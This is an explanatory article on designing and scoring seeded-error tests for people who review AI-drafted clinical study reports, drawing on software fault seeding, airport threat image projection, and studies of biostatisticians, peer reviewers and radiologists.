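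The regulation in the letter governs drug production, so FDA could not simply cite it against a company with a faulty CSR. Other laws may apply. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that a company that submits false AI-generated data to FDA without independent verification may commit a material misrepresentation, even unintentionally. The firm does not cite a case in which FDA has applied the law this way to an AI-drafted report. Still, a drug company would find it hard to justify checking a report on patient deaths less carefully than FDA expects it to check a manufacturing procedure.

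### Whether regulators set a catch rate

Neither the joint principles nor the Purolea letter sets a minimum catch rate or requires a seeded-error test. FDA asked Purolea to make sure its documents are accurate but did not specify how a reviewer should show this. EMA likewise expects correct text in its passage on product information but does not say how many errors a reviewer must be able to find.

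FDA's draft guidance would have companies adjust their performance criteria to the risk of the model and its particular use, which would make a universal minimum unlikely. A company might then need a higher catch rate for wrong death counts than for wrong visit dates. E6(R3) lets companies satisfy its principles in different ways, so a company could include a seeded-error test in its quality system.

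Regulators have good reasons not to set a minimum catch rate. A company could easily reach 95% by planting obvious errors, and a reviewer who found 60% of very subtle ones might be better at the job. A regulator that set a minimum would also have to specify the errors, the documents and the scoring.

A company can satisfy an inspector's questions about its human check without measuring anything, by showing training records, completed checklists and signatures, but a careless reviewer can produce all of these too. The eighth joint principle goes further, at least for the uses it covers, because it includes assessing human-AI interactions. In a drafting workflow, a company would need to find out what its reviewers do when the model gives them a wrong sentence, and the most direct way is to plant some wrong sentences. Whoever runs the assessment can choose the data and metrics, provided they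 suit the intended use.

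## How to build and score a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test needs a thoroughly checked report, a set of planted errors, and reviewers who don't know where the errors are. The catch rate depends on where the errors go and on what counts as finding one, so the company should settle both before the review starts.

### Preparing the documents

A good starting point is the CSR of a finished trial that the reviewers have never worked on. To test the review of AI drafts, the company can have its drafting tool write the report from the final TFLs, then correct the draft until its experts find nothing more to fix. The company then stores the corrected report and its sources with their hashes, and makes every test copy from this frozen version.

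A frozen copy may still contain errors. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter from a software testing textbook, uses a short program as its example. One of the textbook's authors used the program regularly and believed it was correct, but they found a fault in it while writing the chapter. A CSR is far longer than that program, so reviewers will probably find some genuine errors in the frozen copy too.

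The next step is to choose the types and severity of the errors. The types listed earlier for AI drafts, from wrong digits to omissions, are a reasonable start. Ideally, the mix would match the errors the company has found in its own drafts. If it has no such records, it can plant equal numbers of each type and report a catch rate for each, because an overall rate would depend on an arbitrary mix.

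People who choose where to put the errors tend to pick sentences that are easy to alter or that they think are important. A program can avoid this by listing every sentence that could contain a given type of error and picking from that list at random. It should put no more than one error in a sentence, so that the scorer can tell which error a comment refers to.

Each change also has to make the text wrong. Software testers have the same difficulty with "equivalent mutants", altered programs that behave exactly like the original. In the textbook's example, a set of tests detected one of four altered programs. One of the three it missed was equivalent to the original, so the fair score was one out of three. In a CSR, changing "24.1%" to "24%" may be acceptable rounding, so an expert should confirm that each planted change is an error.

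The answer key records every change. For the invented trial, part of it might look like this:

| Type | Frozen copy | Test copy | Places changed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | Nausea in 38 of 158 patients (24.1%) | Nausea in 36 of 158 patients (22.8%) | Safety section, synopsis | Minor |
| Wrong denominator | Headache in 30 of 158 patients (19.0%) | Headache in 30 of 160 patients (18.8%) | Safety section | Minor |
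| Unsupported interpretation | No statement | "Nausea resolved as patients adjusted to the drug." | Safety section | Major |
| Omission | Three patients stopped treatment because of liver injury. | No statement | Safety section, synopsis, conclusions | Critical |

Here the changed nausea count is still the highest in the drug group, so it does not contradict a sentence that calls nausea the most common adverse event. The omission leaves no wrong words to mark in the test copy, so the scorer should accept a comment that the liver injuries are missing, wherever it appears in the report.

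### Making planted errors realistic

Writing convincing errors by hand is slow, but a language model can do much of it. In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o plant errors in chest X-ray reports. They chose 12 types of error by studying mistakes radiologists had marked in AI-written reports and by asking radiologists about mistakes people make. The types include a wrong severity, a finding on the wrong side of the body, an invented finding and a measurement in the wrong units.

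For each report, a program draws three of the 12 error types. It first searches the report for keywords so that, for example, it asks GPT-4o to change a measurement only if the report contains one. According to Rao and colleagues, three errors give some variety while keeping the report similar to the original. A CSR is much longer and could hold more errors, but people find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so seeding very many would probably inflate the catch rate.

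A clinician compared 100 of the altered reports with their originals and judged that a person or an AI could realistically have made all the errors in 83 of them. For a test on CSRs, an expert should remove implausible errors before the reviewers see them, since an absurd sentence is easy to catch. A plausible error may still be easier or harder to find than a genuine one, and the clinician's ratings did not measure this.

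Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often skipped some of the requested error types and inserted simpler errors, so they marked the neglected types as priorities in the prompt. One of their examples lists three types of error, but five sentences differ from the original report. A scorer who counted three planted errors in that report would calculate the wrong catch rate. It is safer to compare the two versions with an ordinary program and build the answer key from the differences.

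None of the 12 error types simply deletes a finding. The closest is a false negation, such as changing "severe acute pulmonary edema" to "no pulmonary edema", which leaves a wrong statement on the page. A company that copied this list for CSRs would not learn whether omissions are caught, so it should add deletions.

### Numbers that appear more than once

In another of the X-ray reports, a breathing tube ended 4.3 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. GPT-4o changed this to 4.3 mm in the findings but left 4.3 cm in the summary, so a reader could notice the contradiction without looking at the X-ray. Rao and colleagues acknowledge such mismatches as a limitation of their method.

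Reviewers are especially likely to catch seeded errors in clinical study reports without checking the source, because these reports repeat their main results. If the experimenter changes the nausea count from 38 to 36 only in the safety section, a reviewer who remembers the 38 from the synopsis may catch the error without opening the safety table. The company might then wrongly conclude that its reviewers check numbers against the source.

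To test source checking, the experimenter has to change the number everywhere it appears in the report and leave the source tables, figures and listings (TFLs) unchanged. Any percentages, comparisons or rankings that depend on the number also have to change. Otherwise, reviewers could find the error without checking the source, as they could with "36 of 158 patients (24.1%)", where the percentage doesn't match the count.

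A number in a real draft can be wrong in one place or everywhere it appears, so a test should include both kinds of error, with a separate catch rate for each.

A planted error's source link should lead where it would for a genuine error of the same type. If the model had mistakenly written 36 instead of 38, the link would lead to the cell containing 38, and anyone who followed it would see the problem. But if the model had taken 36 from the interim table, the link would lead to that table, and the numbers would match.

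### Running the test

Reviewers should also receive clean reports, so that the company can see how often they mark correct text as wrong. A person can't review both versions of the same report, because the differences would give away the errors. With two reports, half the reviewers can receive the first with errors and the second clean, and the other half the reverse. Lu and colleagues did not need to split the reports this way when they tested the automated versions of PROVE, since a program can check both copies.

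Reviewers should have their usual time, tools and instructions. They can know that the company runs such tests, but not how many errors the report contains or where they are. Nobody can tell them how many errors a real draft contains. If they know that a test report contains 15, they may keep looking until they find 15, or stop once they have.

The company also has to decide whether to plant the errors before or after the automated checks. Planting them before tests the whole workflow, including any flags that the programmed checks or the LLM judge raise for the reviewer, while planting them afterwards tests the reviewer alone. But a reviewer mostly needs to find errors that the automated checks have missed, and a random set of planted errors will include many that the checks would have caught. One solution is to run the checks on the test copy before the reviewer sees it, and to report the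 reviewer's catch rate separately for flagged and unflagged errors.

Test copies must never enter the submission chain. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, quotes a software-engineering guide's warning that inserting faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". A company should keep the copies on a separate system with restricted access and list everyone who has one.

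Before submission, a program can compare the hash of the final report with those of the test copies. This will find an unchanged copy, but not an edited one or a paragraph pasted into another document, so the program should also search the final report for each planted sentence in the answer key. For omissions, it should check that the deleted statements are present.

### Scoring what reviewers find

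A company should report a third measure alongside the catch rate and precision (the share of marked places that are real errors):

false alarms per document = correct passages marked ÷ documents reviewed

Suppose a test copy contains 15 planted errors and a reviewer marks 20 places. Ten of the marks are on planted errors, so the catch rate is 10 out of 15, or 67%. An expert then checks the other ten marks and finds that four are on real errors that nobody had planted and six are false alarms, where the text was correct. Precision, the share of marks that are on real or planted errors, is therefore 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the scorer had counted every mark outside the answer key as a false alarm, precision would have been 50%.

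Precision in a test can mislead because it depends on how many errors the experimenter planted. If the same reviewer found the only error in a real draft and raised the same six false alarms, precision would be one out of seven, or 14%. The number of false alarms per document would still be six, so it is more useful for estimating the follow-up work.

The scorer also needs a rule for near misses. Lu and colleagues report that biostatisticians who reviewed the PROVE tables by hand often marked a suspicious value next to the planted one. A strict rule counts a mark only if it identifies the changed value. A more lenient rule also accepts a mark on the right sentence or table row if the comment describes the problem. A company can report results under both rules. Neither should count a comment such as "please check all the numbers in this table". Ideally, two people would score the marks without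 knowing which reviewer or test group they came from.

A reviewer may notice an error without fully correcting it, for example by writing "please verify" beside the wrong nausea count but leaving it at 36, or by correcting it in the safety section but not in the synopsis. The scorer should therefore record both whether the reviewer noticed each error and whether the final text is right everywhere. A reviewer who notices 10 of 15 errors but fully corrects 8 has a catch rate of 67% and a correction rate of 53%. Reviewers occasionally remove an error by accident while rewriting a sentence for style, which counts as a correction but not as a catch.

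Recording when the reviewer finds each error also shows how quickly testing is progressing. Cameron defines a measure of this progress, the share of planted faults found by a given time. If reviewers find almost nothing in their last two hours, another day is unlikely to help much.

### How much a small test can tell

A catch rate from 15 errors is very imprecise. If a reviewer finds seven, the observed rate is 47%, but a reviewer whose long-run rate is 35% or 60% could easily get the same score. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible long-run rates. For an observed rate p and n planted errors, the 95% interval is:

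(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The results for three tests are:

| Errors found | Catch rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 15 | 47% | 25% to 70% |
| 70 of 150 | 47% | 39% to 55% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |

The last row shows why this formula is better than the simpler one in many introductory textbooks. The simpler formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, but a reviewer who finds all 15 errors may still miss one in five in the long run.

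Comparing two groups takes more errors than most people would expect. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors with one procedure and 70% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly this many planted errors in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.50)² ≈ 90

Telling 50% from 60% would take about 385 per group.

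All these calculations assume that catches are independent. In practice, results from the same reviewer are correlated, because a careful reviewer finds more of all the errors. If each reviewer sees m errors and the correlation between two results from the same reviewer is ρ, the required number of errors increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 15 errors per reviewer and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. The company would then need about 216 errors, or 15 reviewers, per group. The interval for 70 out of 150 would widen from 39–55% to about 35–59%.

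Giving every reviewer the same errors can also skew the scores. If ten reviewers read the same report containing 15 errors, the test produces 150 results but covers only 15 errors, and a few unusually easy ones could raise everyone's score. Drawing a new set of errors for each reviewer, or at least for each small group, would reduce this risk.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors a document contains. The method comes from software testing. H. D. Mills suggested it in internal memoranda, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force. Biologists use a similar calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

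If reviewers find the same share of genuine errors as of planted ones, then:

genuine total = genuine errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 errors in a copy of a new draft. Reviewers find 12 of these and also find nine genuine errors. The estimated total of genuine errors is 9 × 20 ÷ 12 = 15, so about six remain. The test copy also still contains the eight planted errors that reviewers missed, so the company should transfer the nine corrections to the real draft rather than use the test copy as the final report.

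This estimate is very sensitive to chance. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 80 genuine errors and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in total. If five of the 25 are planted, the estimate of genuine errors is exactly 80. If six are planted, it falls to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105. In the CSR example, the Wilson interval for 12 out of 20 is 39% to 78%, which would put the genuine total between about 12 and 23. Even this range doesn't include the chance variation in how many genuine errors the reviewers found.

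The more serious weakness is the assumption that planted and genuine errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the draft has 30 genuine errors, many of them omissions or subtle misinterpretations. Reviewers find nine (30%) of these but 60% of the planted errors, because most of the planted ones are wrong digits. The formula still gives a total of 15 genuine errors, so the company would think that six remain when there are 21. If the planted errors were harder to find than the genuine ones, the estimate would be too high.

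Sorting the errors by difficulty can help, and the Air Force report includes two models that do this. Suppose ten of the 20 planted errors were wrong numbers, of which reviewers found nine, and ten were omissions, of which they found three. If their nine genuine finds consisted of five wrong numbers and four omissions, the separate estimates would be:

wrong numbers: 5 × 10 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.6

omissions: 4 × 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 13.3

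The total is now about 19 instead of 15, and most of the remaining errors are omissions. But the omission estimate is based on only three planted omissions being caught, and a fourth catch would lower it from 13.3 to 10. Sorting also can't correct for differences within a category, such as genuine omissions that are subtler than the planted ones.

*Fault-Based Testing* calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" but considers a prediction with known weaknesses better than a guess. That view seems right for CSRs if the company reports the estimate as a rough range. It would be a mistake to release a report because the formula's estimate is close to zero.

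### Isolating the effect of AI authorship

A company may want to know whether reviewers miss more errors when AI wrote the draft. Comparing catch rates for ordinary AI and human drafts may not answer this, because the drafts may contain different errors and reviewers usually know who wrote them. Reviewers might miss errors in AI drafts because the text is smooth and uniform, or because they trust the tool too much. Those who distrust AI might check its drafts more carefully.

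A better experiment would plant the same errors in an AI-written and a human-written report of the same trial. It would then vary the author label separately, so that some reviewers of each draft believe AI wrote it and others believe a person did. The results might look like this, with invented catch rates:

| Actual author | Label says AI | Label says a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 60% |
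| Person | 60% | 70% |

A company that used only correct labels would compare 50% with 70% and find a difference of 20 percentage points. In this example, 10 of those points come from the text and 10 from the label. If the label causes the problem, training or a change in instructions might help, but if the text causes it, the company may have to change how the tool writes.

Both drafts should come from the same TFLs, and experts should correct the genuine errors in each. The experimenter then chooses facts that appear in both drafts and alters them in the same way. If the AI draft is much longer, reviewers will have less time for each page. The experimenter should keep this difference in length when studying the tool as the company uses it, but match the lengths when studying only writing style.

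Each reviewer could read four reports from different trials, one for each cell of the table, with the order and the trials rotated between reviewers. This compares each reviewer with themselves, so one unusually careful person can't distort the result. The experiment would need about 750 planted-error results to detect two 10-point effects reliably, before adjusting for each reviewer contributing several results. It would need many more to show that the label affects AI text differently from human text.

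Half the labels would be false, so the company should get ethical approval and tell reviewers the truth afterwards. It could avoid the deception by comparing correct labels with no label, but reviewers might guess the author from the style. Even the full experiment would not show which kind of draft ends up with fewer errors, because both kinds start with the same number.

### Planting errors during live work

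People may behave differently in an announced test than on an ordinary working day. One way to avoid this is to plant errors in their real work. The best-known use of this method is at airports, but Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar screens or inspect industrial products.

Many airports now use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it projected one. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the projected item, since the bag may also contain a real threat.

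In the largest study discussed here, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years. The software projected items onto 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected items were also more likely to find the real ones, so planted items could help identify the better screeners. But on average screeners found a larger share of the projected items, so their scores on planted items overstated how well they caught real ones.

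Some projected items look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined images from an airport's projection system. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Items at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through a solid object were not. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that without the odd angles, screeners would have missed slightly more of the projected items (12.8% instead of 11.7%). In a CSR, a planted percentage with two decimal places would stand out if all the others had one.

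Judging individuals takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of items:

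new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the new number of items divided by the old number. Going from 100 items to 15 makes k 0.15 and reduces the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.26. CSR reviewers may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, so their reliability will not be exactly 0.26. But a company should be very reluctant to reward or discipline a reviewer based on 15 planted errors.

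The screeners' scores also rose over the four years, until many were close to the maximum and the test could no longer distinguish well between screeners. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images as the average score approaches 90%. A company that did the same with planted errors could distinguish its reviewers more easily, but it would need to keep some errors of constant difficulty to compare new catch rates directly with old ones.

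*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) set out a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to compare screeners' performance on real and projected threats. A drug company could do something similar by restoring genuine errors from its old drafts and mixing them with invented ones. If reviewers caught far more of the invented errors, the company would know that its catch rate for invented errors overstated how well reviewers catch genuine ones. Even the catch rate for restored errors would be somewhat too high, because the company can restore only errors that somebody once found.

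Planting errors in a live CSR draft is riskier than projecting a fake gun onto a screener's X-ray image. The gun appears only on the screener's display, and the system removes it within moments. A wrong number in a shared draft may stay there for days, long enough for a statistician to try to explain it and a colleague to copy it into the clinical summary.

If a company wants to test reviewers during live work, the review software should show the planted errors only on one reviewer's screen and leave the master file unchanged. When the reviewer finishes the section, the software should reveal and remove every planted error, including those the reviewer missed. The reviewer then has to check the restored passages against their sources. If the software can't do this, it is safer to give the reviewer a separate test report, though the conditions are slightly less natural.

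## Catch rates in documents not written by AI

Seven biostatisticians searched the tables of simulated cancer trials for planted errors and found slightly less than half of them. This result, which Lu and colleagues published with their test of PROVE, is the evidence closest to clinical reporting. Other researchers have tested journal readers, peer reviewers and radiologists, and found average catch rates from less than 5% to almost 90%. No language model wrote any of these documents, so trust in AI can't have affected how closely people read them.

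### Biostatisticians checking trial tables

Lu and colleagues picked seven of their ten synthetic packages at random and assigned each to a different biostatistician. The biostatisticians received the tables as Word files, along with the SDTM and ADaM datasets. They could not use AI, but they could run checks in the statistical programming languages R or SAS. The researchers asked them to concentrate on the contents of the tables, not the formatting, and to mark anything suspicious in the Word files. Each biostatistician had to review the package for at least 15 minutes, and the researchers encouraged them to continue for up to 45 more.

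Reviewers caught 46.7% of the planted errors on average, with individual catch rates from 20.0% to 66.7%. Their average precision was 52.6%, so nearly half of a typical reviewer's marks were not on planted errors.

Some reviewers seem to have marked things much more readily than others. The paper does not list each person's results, but it gives the range of a combined score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

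All reviewers had F1 scores between 0.333 and 0.500. The reviewer who found the fewest errors caught 20% of them and must have raised no false alarms, because an F1 of 0.333 at that catch rate requires 100% precision. The reviewer who found two-thirds of the errors must have had a precision of 40% or less, since higher precision would have put the F1 above 0.500. If that package contained 15 errors, the reviewer found ten and wrongly marked at least 15 other places.

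These two reviewers may have been about equally good at noticing oddities and differed mainly in how sure they wanted to be before marking one. As with a lenient LLM judge, a company would usually prefer the second reviewer, and it might get more like that by telling reviewers to mark anything doubtful.

Luck probably also contributed to the range. Even if all seven had the same long-run catch rate, scores based on about 15 errors would typically differ from that rate by about 13 percentage points.

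The biostatisticians often missed errors in the tables of tumour response, duration of response, cancer drugs, and progression-free survival by subgroup, and in the adverse-event hierarchy. To find these errors, a reviewer often has to recompute a number or compare it with another row or table, because it looks plausible by itself.

Many of the false alarms were on hazard ratios, confidence intervals and related rows for progression-free survival, which suggests that the reviewers gave the main results the most attention. When a reviewer marked a value next to the altered one, it counted as both a false alarm and a miss. A more lenient scoring rule would have raised both the catch rate and the precision, but the paper does not report by how much.

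Some of the scores don't fit the stated design of 15 errors per package. The median score among the seven reviewers was 50%, which would be 7.5 errors out of 15. The automated checks caught 13 out of 14 errors on one package, and their scores of 0.385 and 0.583 on two others match 5 out of 13 and 7 out of 12. At least three of the ten packages therefore had fewer than 15 scored errors, and the paper does not explain why. Two random changes may have landed on the same cell, or a package may have had no suitable place for one of them. Either way, the printed catch rates would still be correct.

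The average is also uncertain because there were only seven reviewers. A rough calculation from the published quartiles gives a 95% range of about 32% to 61%.

A company's own reviewers would probably do better on similar tables, because they usually know the trial and have far more than an hour to check a full set of outputs. Lu and colleagues chose the time limit partly by reference to PROVE, which needed less than half that time, but a program reads tables much faster than a person. They describe the human arm as limited-time QC, not a substitute for independent programming.

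Other features of the test made it easier than real work. The researchers planted only errors that broke one of PROVE's rules, so every error contradicted another number or was impossible on its own. A reviewer could have found many of them without opening the datasets. The choice of errors also favoured PROVE, whose best version caught 99.3% of them, and PROVE's developers ran the comparison. The human catch rate is more useful as a warning about quick manual checks than as a measure of how far software outperforms statisticians.

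The packages also contained no prose, so the biostatisticians never had to judge whether a phrase like "generally well tolerated" was fair, or notice that a safety section had left something out.

### Readers of a flawed trial paper

People did far worse with a real journal article. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 readers, from medical students to professors, a published paper on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. They asked the readers to check the results tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot all be true.

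None of the 39 discrepancies was planted. The researchers knew of 37 from earlier work, and the readers found the other two. The 260 readers made 474 detections out of a possible 10,140 (39 per reader), a catch rate of 4.7%. Most readers (62%) found none, although one found 26.

Readers could have found many of the discrepancies with simple arithmetic. The control group had 200 patients, so each patient was 0.5% of the group and the 18.1% in one table was impossible. A measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the paper reported −29.3. None of the 260 readers noticed that the results also implied one patient had a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative values. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy found most often, a significant difference in heart function between the groups at the start.

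The score was low partly because many participants did not look for errors as instructed. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Others had read the results for possible conclusions or compared the two treatments, which is how people normally read a trial report. A general instruction to look for errors was apparently not enough to change that habit. A QC procedure that makes the reviewer tick off every number against its source should help, because the reviewer can't complete it by reading for the conclusion.

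Half the readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes. Readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies, so inexperience and short reading time are unlikely to explain the whole gap between this result and the biostatisticians' 46.7%.

The errors themselves may explain some of the difference. Those in the heart-failure paper had already survived the authors' checks, peer review and a later statistical review by the journal, so those checks had probably removed the ones that were easiest to catch. Planted errors include some that any earlier check would have removed.

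Cole and colleagues had criticised the same paper before and wanted journals to tell readers about known discrepancies, so a low score supported their case. But they scored the readers generously. If a reader pointed out a few errors of one type in a table, the researchers credited that reader with every error of that type there. They also left out problems that did not meet their strict definition. The true share may be lower than 4.7%, because the paper could contain discrepancies that neither the researchers nor the readers found.

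### Peer reviewers

Journal peer reviewers look for weaknesses in a paper's design and reasoning, so their task is more like an expert's reading of a CSR than line-by-line QC.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest experiment, which involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each of the three test papers had nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

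The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding such a serious flaw is a good reason to reject a paper, but the causation could partly run the other way. The researchers could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and someone who has decided to reject a paper will want to list the reasons, while someone who likes it may let a weakness pass.

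EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment on how a study's result affects its reviewers. The researchers sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference between treatments. They also rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical.

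The same could happen inside a drug company, where most people hope that the trial succeeded. A company could check for this in a seeded-error test by planting some errors that make the drug look better and others that make it look worse, then comparing the catch rates. If reviewers caught fewer of the errors that favor the drug, which are the more dangerous kind, an overall catch rate would not show it.

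Training helped the *BMJ* reviewers a little. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned them to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, according to ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes changes in scientific publishing. Six months later there was no evidence of a benefit. A company that trains its reviewers should therefore test them on the day of the course and again several months later.

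Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion from ten studies. Training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Reminding reviewers by email to check the items on a reporting checklist probably has little or no effect on how complete the papers are. Checklists could still be useful for AI drafts. An email is easy to ignore, but a company can require its reviewers to fill in each item rather than assume that the checklist works because everyone has received it.

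Personal accountability may not improve checking. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) describes an experiment in which a medical journal sent 420 reviewers a modified version of a paper it had accepted. Some reviewers had to sign their reports, and some did not know who had written the paper. The 221 people who sent back a report mentioned two of the paper's weaknesses on average, and neither signing nor hiding the authors' names made a significant difference. A signature may have more effect on a CSR, because the person who signs it takes on more responsibility than a peer reviewer does. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of a careful check.

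### Radiologists proofreading reports

Radiologists have the highest catch rates. Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) collected 200 radiology reports from one institution and inserted 150 errors into 100 of them. Six radiologists then looked for the errors. The two senior radiologists caught 89.3% on average, and the better of them caught 94.7%. The others were attending physicians, who were fully qualified but less senior, and residents, who were still in training. Both groups caught 80.0%. The fastest reader averaged 25 seconds per report.

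Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran a similar test with twelve radiologists and got lower scores. They used 100 emergency reports in Chinese, half of which contained a total of 64 planted errors. Individual catch rates ranged from 35.9% to 93.8%. Averaging the published counts gives 81% for the senior radiologists, 68% for the attendings and 45% for the residents. Each radiologist took between 109 and 193 seconds per report. Precision was 84% to 97%, much higher than among the biostatisticians.

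Shen and colleagues also cite a study in which people checking head scan reports caught 33% to 69% of the factual errors, so radiologists evidently don't always catch nine out of ten. This appears to be the study described in *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, although Shen and colleagues name a different AI model.

These errors are easier to find than most errors in a CSR because the contradictory statements are usually on the same page, as with the altered breathing-tube measurement in the chest X-ray report. In one example from the Chinese study, the findings mention a bone fragment in the left little finger, but the "impression" (the summary at the end) says it is in the right little finger.

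The same applies to omissions. One report gives its impression as "Normal study" but describes thickening and fluid in the sinuses a few lines earlier. The twelve radiologists caught about 62% of the omissions, which is very weak evidence of whether a CSR reviewer would notice that three liver injuries are missing from the whole draft. Some of the other planted errors were spelling mistakes, which a reviewer can find without any source.

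The paper has a few discrepancies. One attending's catches by error type add up to 41, but the reported total is 44. The abstract gives a resident's catch rate for omissions as 25%, while the detailed results give 5 out of 12, or 42%. These discrepancies do not change the overall findings, but the rates for each error type are less reliable than the totals. A programmed check that added up the rows would have found the first discrepancy.

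Planted errors may not have been much easier to find than genuine ones in this setting. The researchers also tested three other radiologists on reports that had failed quality control at two hospitals and contained 60 errors. The attending caught 71.7% and the resident 61.7%, rates at least as high as those of radiologists of the same rank on the planted errors. However, the hospitals had already rejected these reports, so the sample left out any errors too subtle for their own checks.

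The mix of planted errors also differed from the mix of real ones. Omissions made up 12 of the 64 planted errors (19%). When a language model searched 800 unreviewed reports, senior radiologists confirmed 117 of its findings as real errors, and 56 of those (48%) were omissions. A test that follows the planted mix could give too little weight to omissions, the most common real error.

A second reader may find different errors from the first. Shen and colleagues measured agreement between radiologists on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two attendings caught 68.8% and 65.6% of the errors, but their agreement score was only 0.02. If that score was calculated error by error, the two together would have caught about 89%. Other pairs agreed more, with scores of up to 0.66, so a second reader would have added less.

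### Why the results differ

The five main studies vary in so many ways that no single difference can explain the spread.

| Study | Task | Time | Access to source | Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Seven biostatisticians checked trial tables | At least 15 minutes, with up to 60 encouraged | Patient datasets | Planted numbers that break a rule | 47% on average |
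| Cole and colleagues | 260 readers checked the tables and figures of a trial paper | Median of 20 minutes | None | Genuine contradictions | 5% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* reviewers assessed three papers | – | None | Planted errors of method | 29% to 33% of major errors |
| Gertz and colleagues | Six radiologists proofread 200 reports | 25 seconds per report for the fastest reader | Report text | Planted omissions, insertions, side confusions and spelling mistakes | 80% to 89%, depending on seniority |
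| Shen and colleagues | Twelve radiologists proofread 100 reports | 109 to 193 seconds per report | Report text | Mostly the same types as in the row above | 36% to 94%, depending on the person |

Review time seems to explain less of the difference in catch rates than one would expect. The fastest radiologist in the 2024 study took about half a minute per planted error (25.1 seconds × 200 reports ÷ 150 errors), and every rank had an average catch rate of at least 80%. The biostatisticians had one to four minutes per error and found less than half of the errors.

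Catch rates probably depend more on what the reviewer has to do to recognise an error. A reviewer can find a left-right error in a radiology report by reading two short passages and remembering the first. To find a wrong count in a set of trial tables, the reviewer may have to choose the right table to compare it with, locate the row and do a calculation. To find biased randomisation, a peer reviewer has to know how a fair trial should assign its patients, because the paper may describe a biased method without contradicting itself.

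Psychologists who study how people check calculations report a similar pattern. People find wrong values more easily than missing details, and they have particular trouble with errors of logic, such as using the wrong variable in an otherwise correct formula. If a spreadsheet formula refers to the wrong column, for example, someone who recalculates the result with the same formula will get the same wrong answer. People are also generally worse at finding other people's errors than their own, so a separate QC reader has a disadvantage as well as a fresh view of the text.

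The amount of text per error matters too. In both radiology tests, half of the short reports contained a planted error, so readers came across one regularly and had good reason to stay alert, whereas a CSR reviewer may read for an hour without finding anything wrong. Shen and colleagues call this kind of radiology test "stress-testing" and warn that the scores do not predict performance in routine work.

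Experience made a large difference in the Chinese study but little in the heart-failure paper, where readers who were not students still found a median of zero discrepancies. This may be because radiologists read and correct reports every day, while publishing research gives little practice in recalculating other people's tables. A company's most senior physician may therefore not be its best QC reader.

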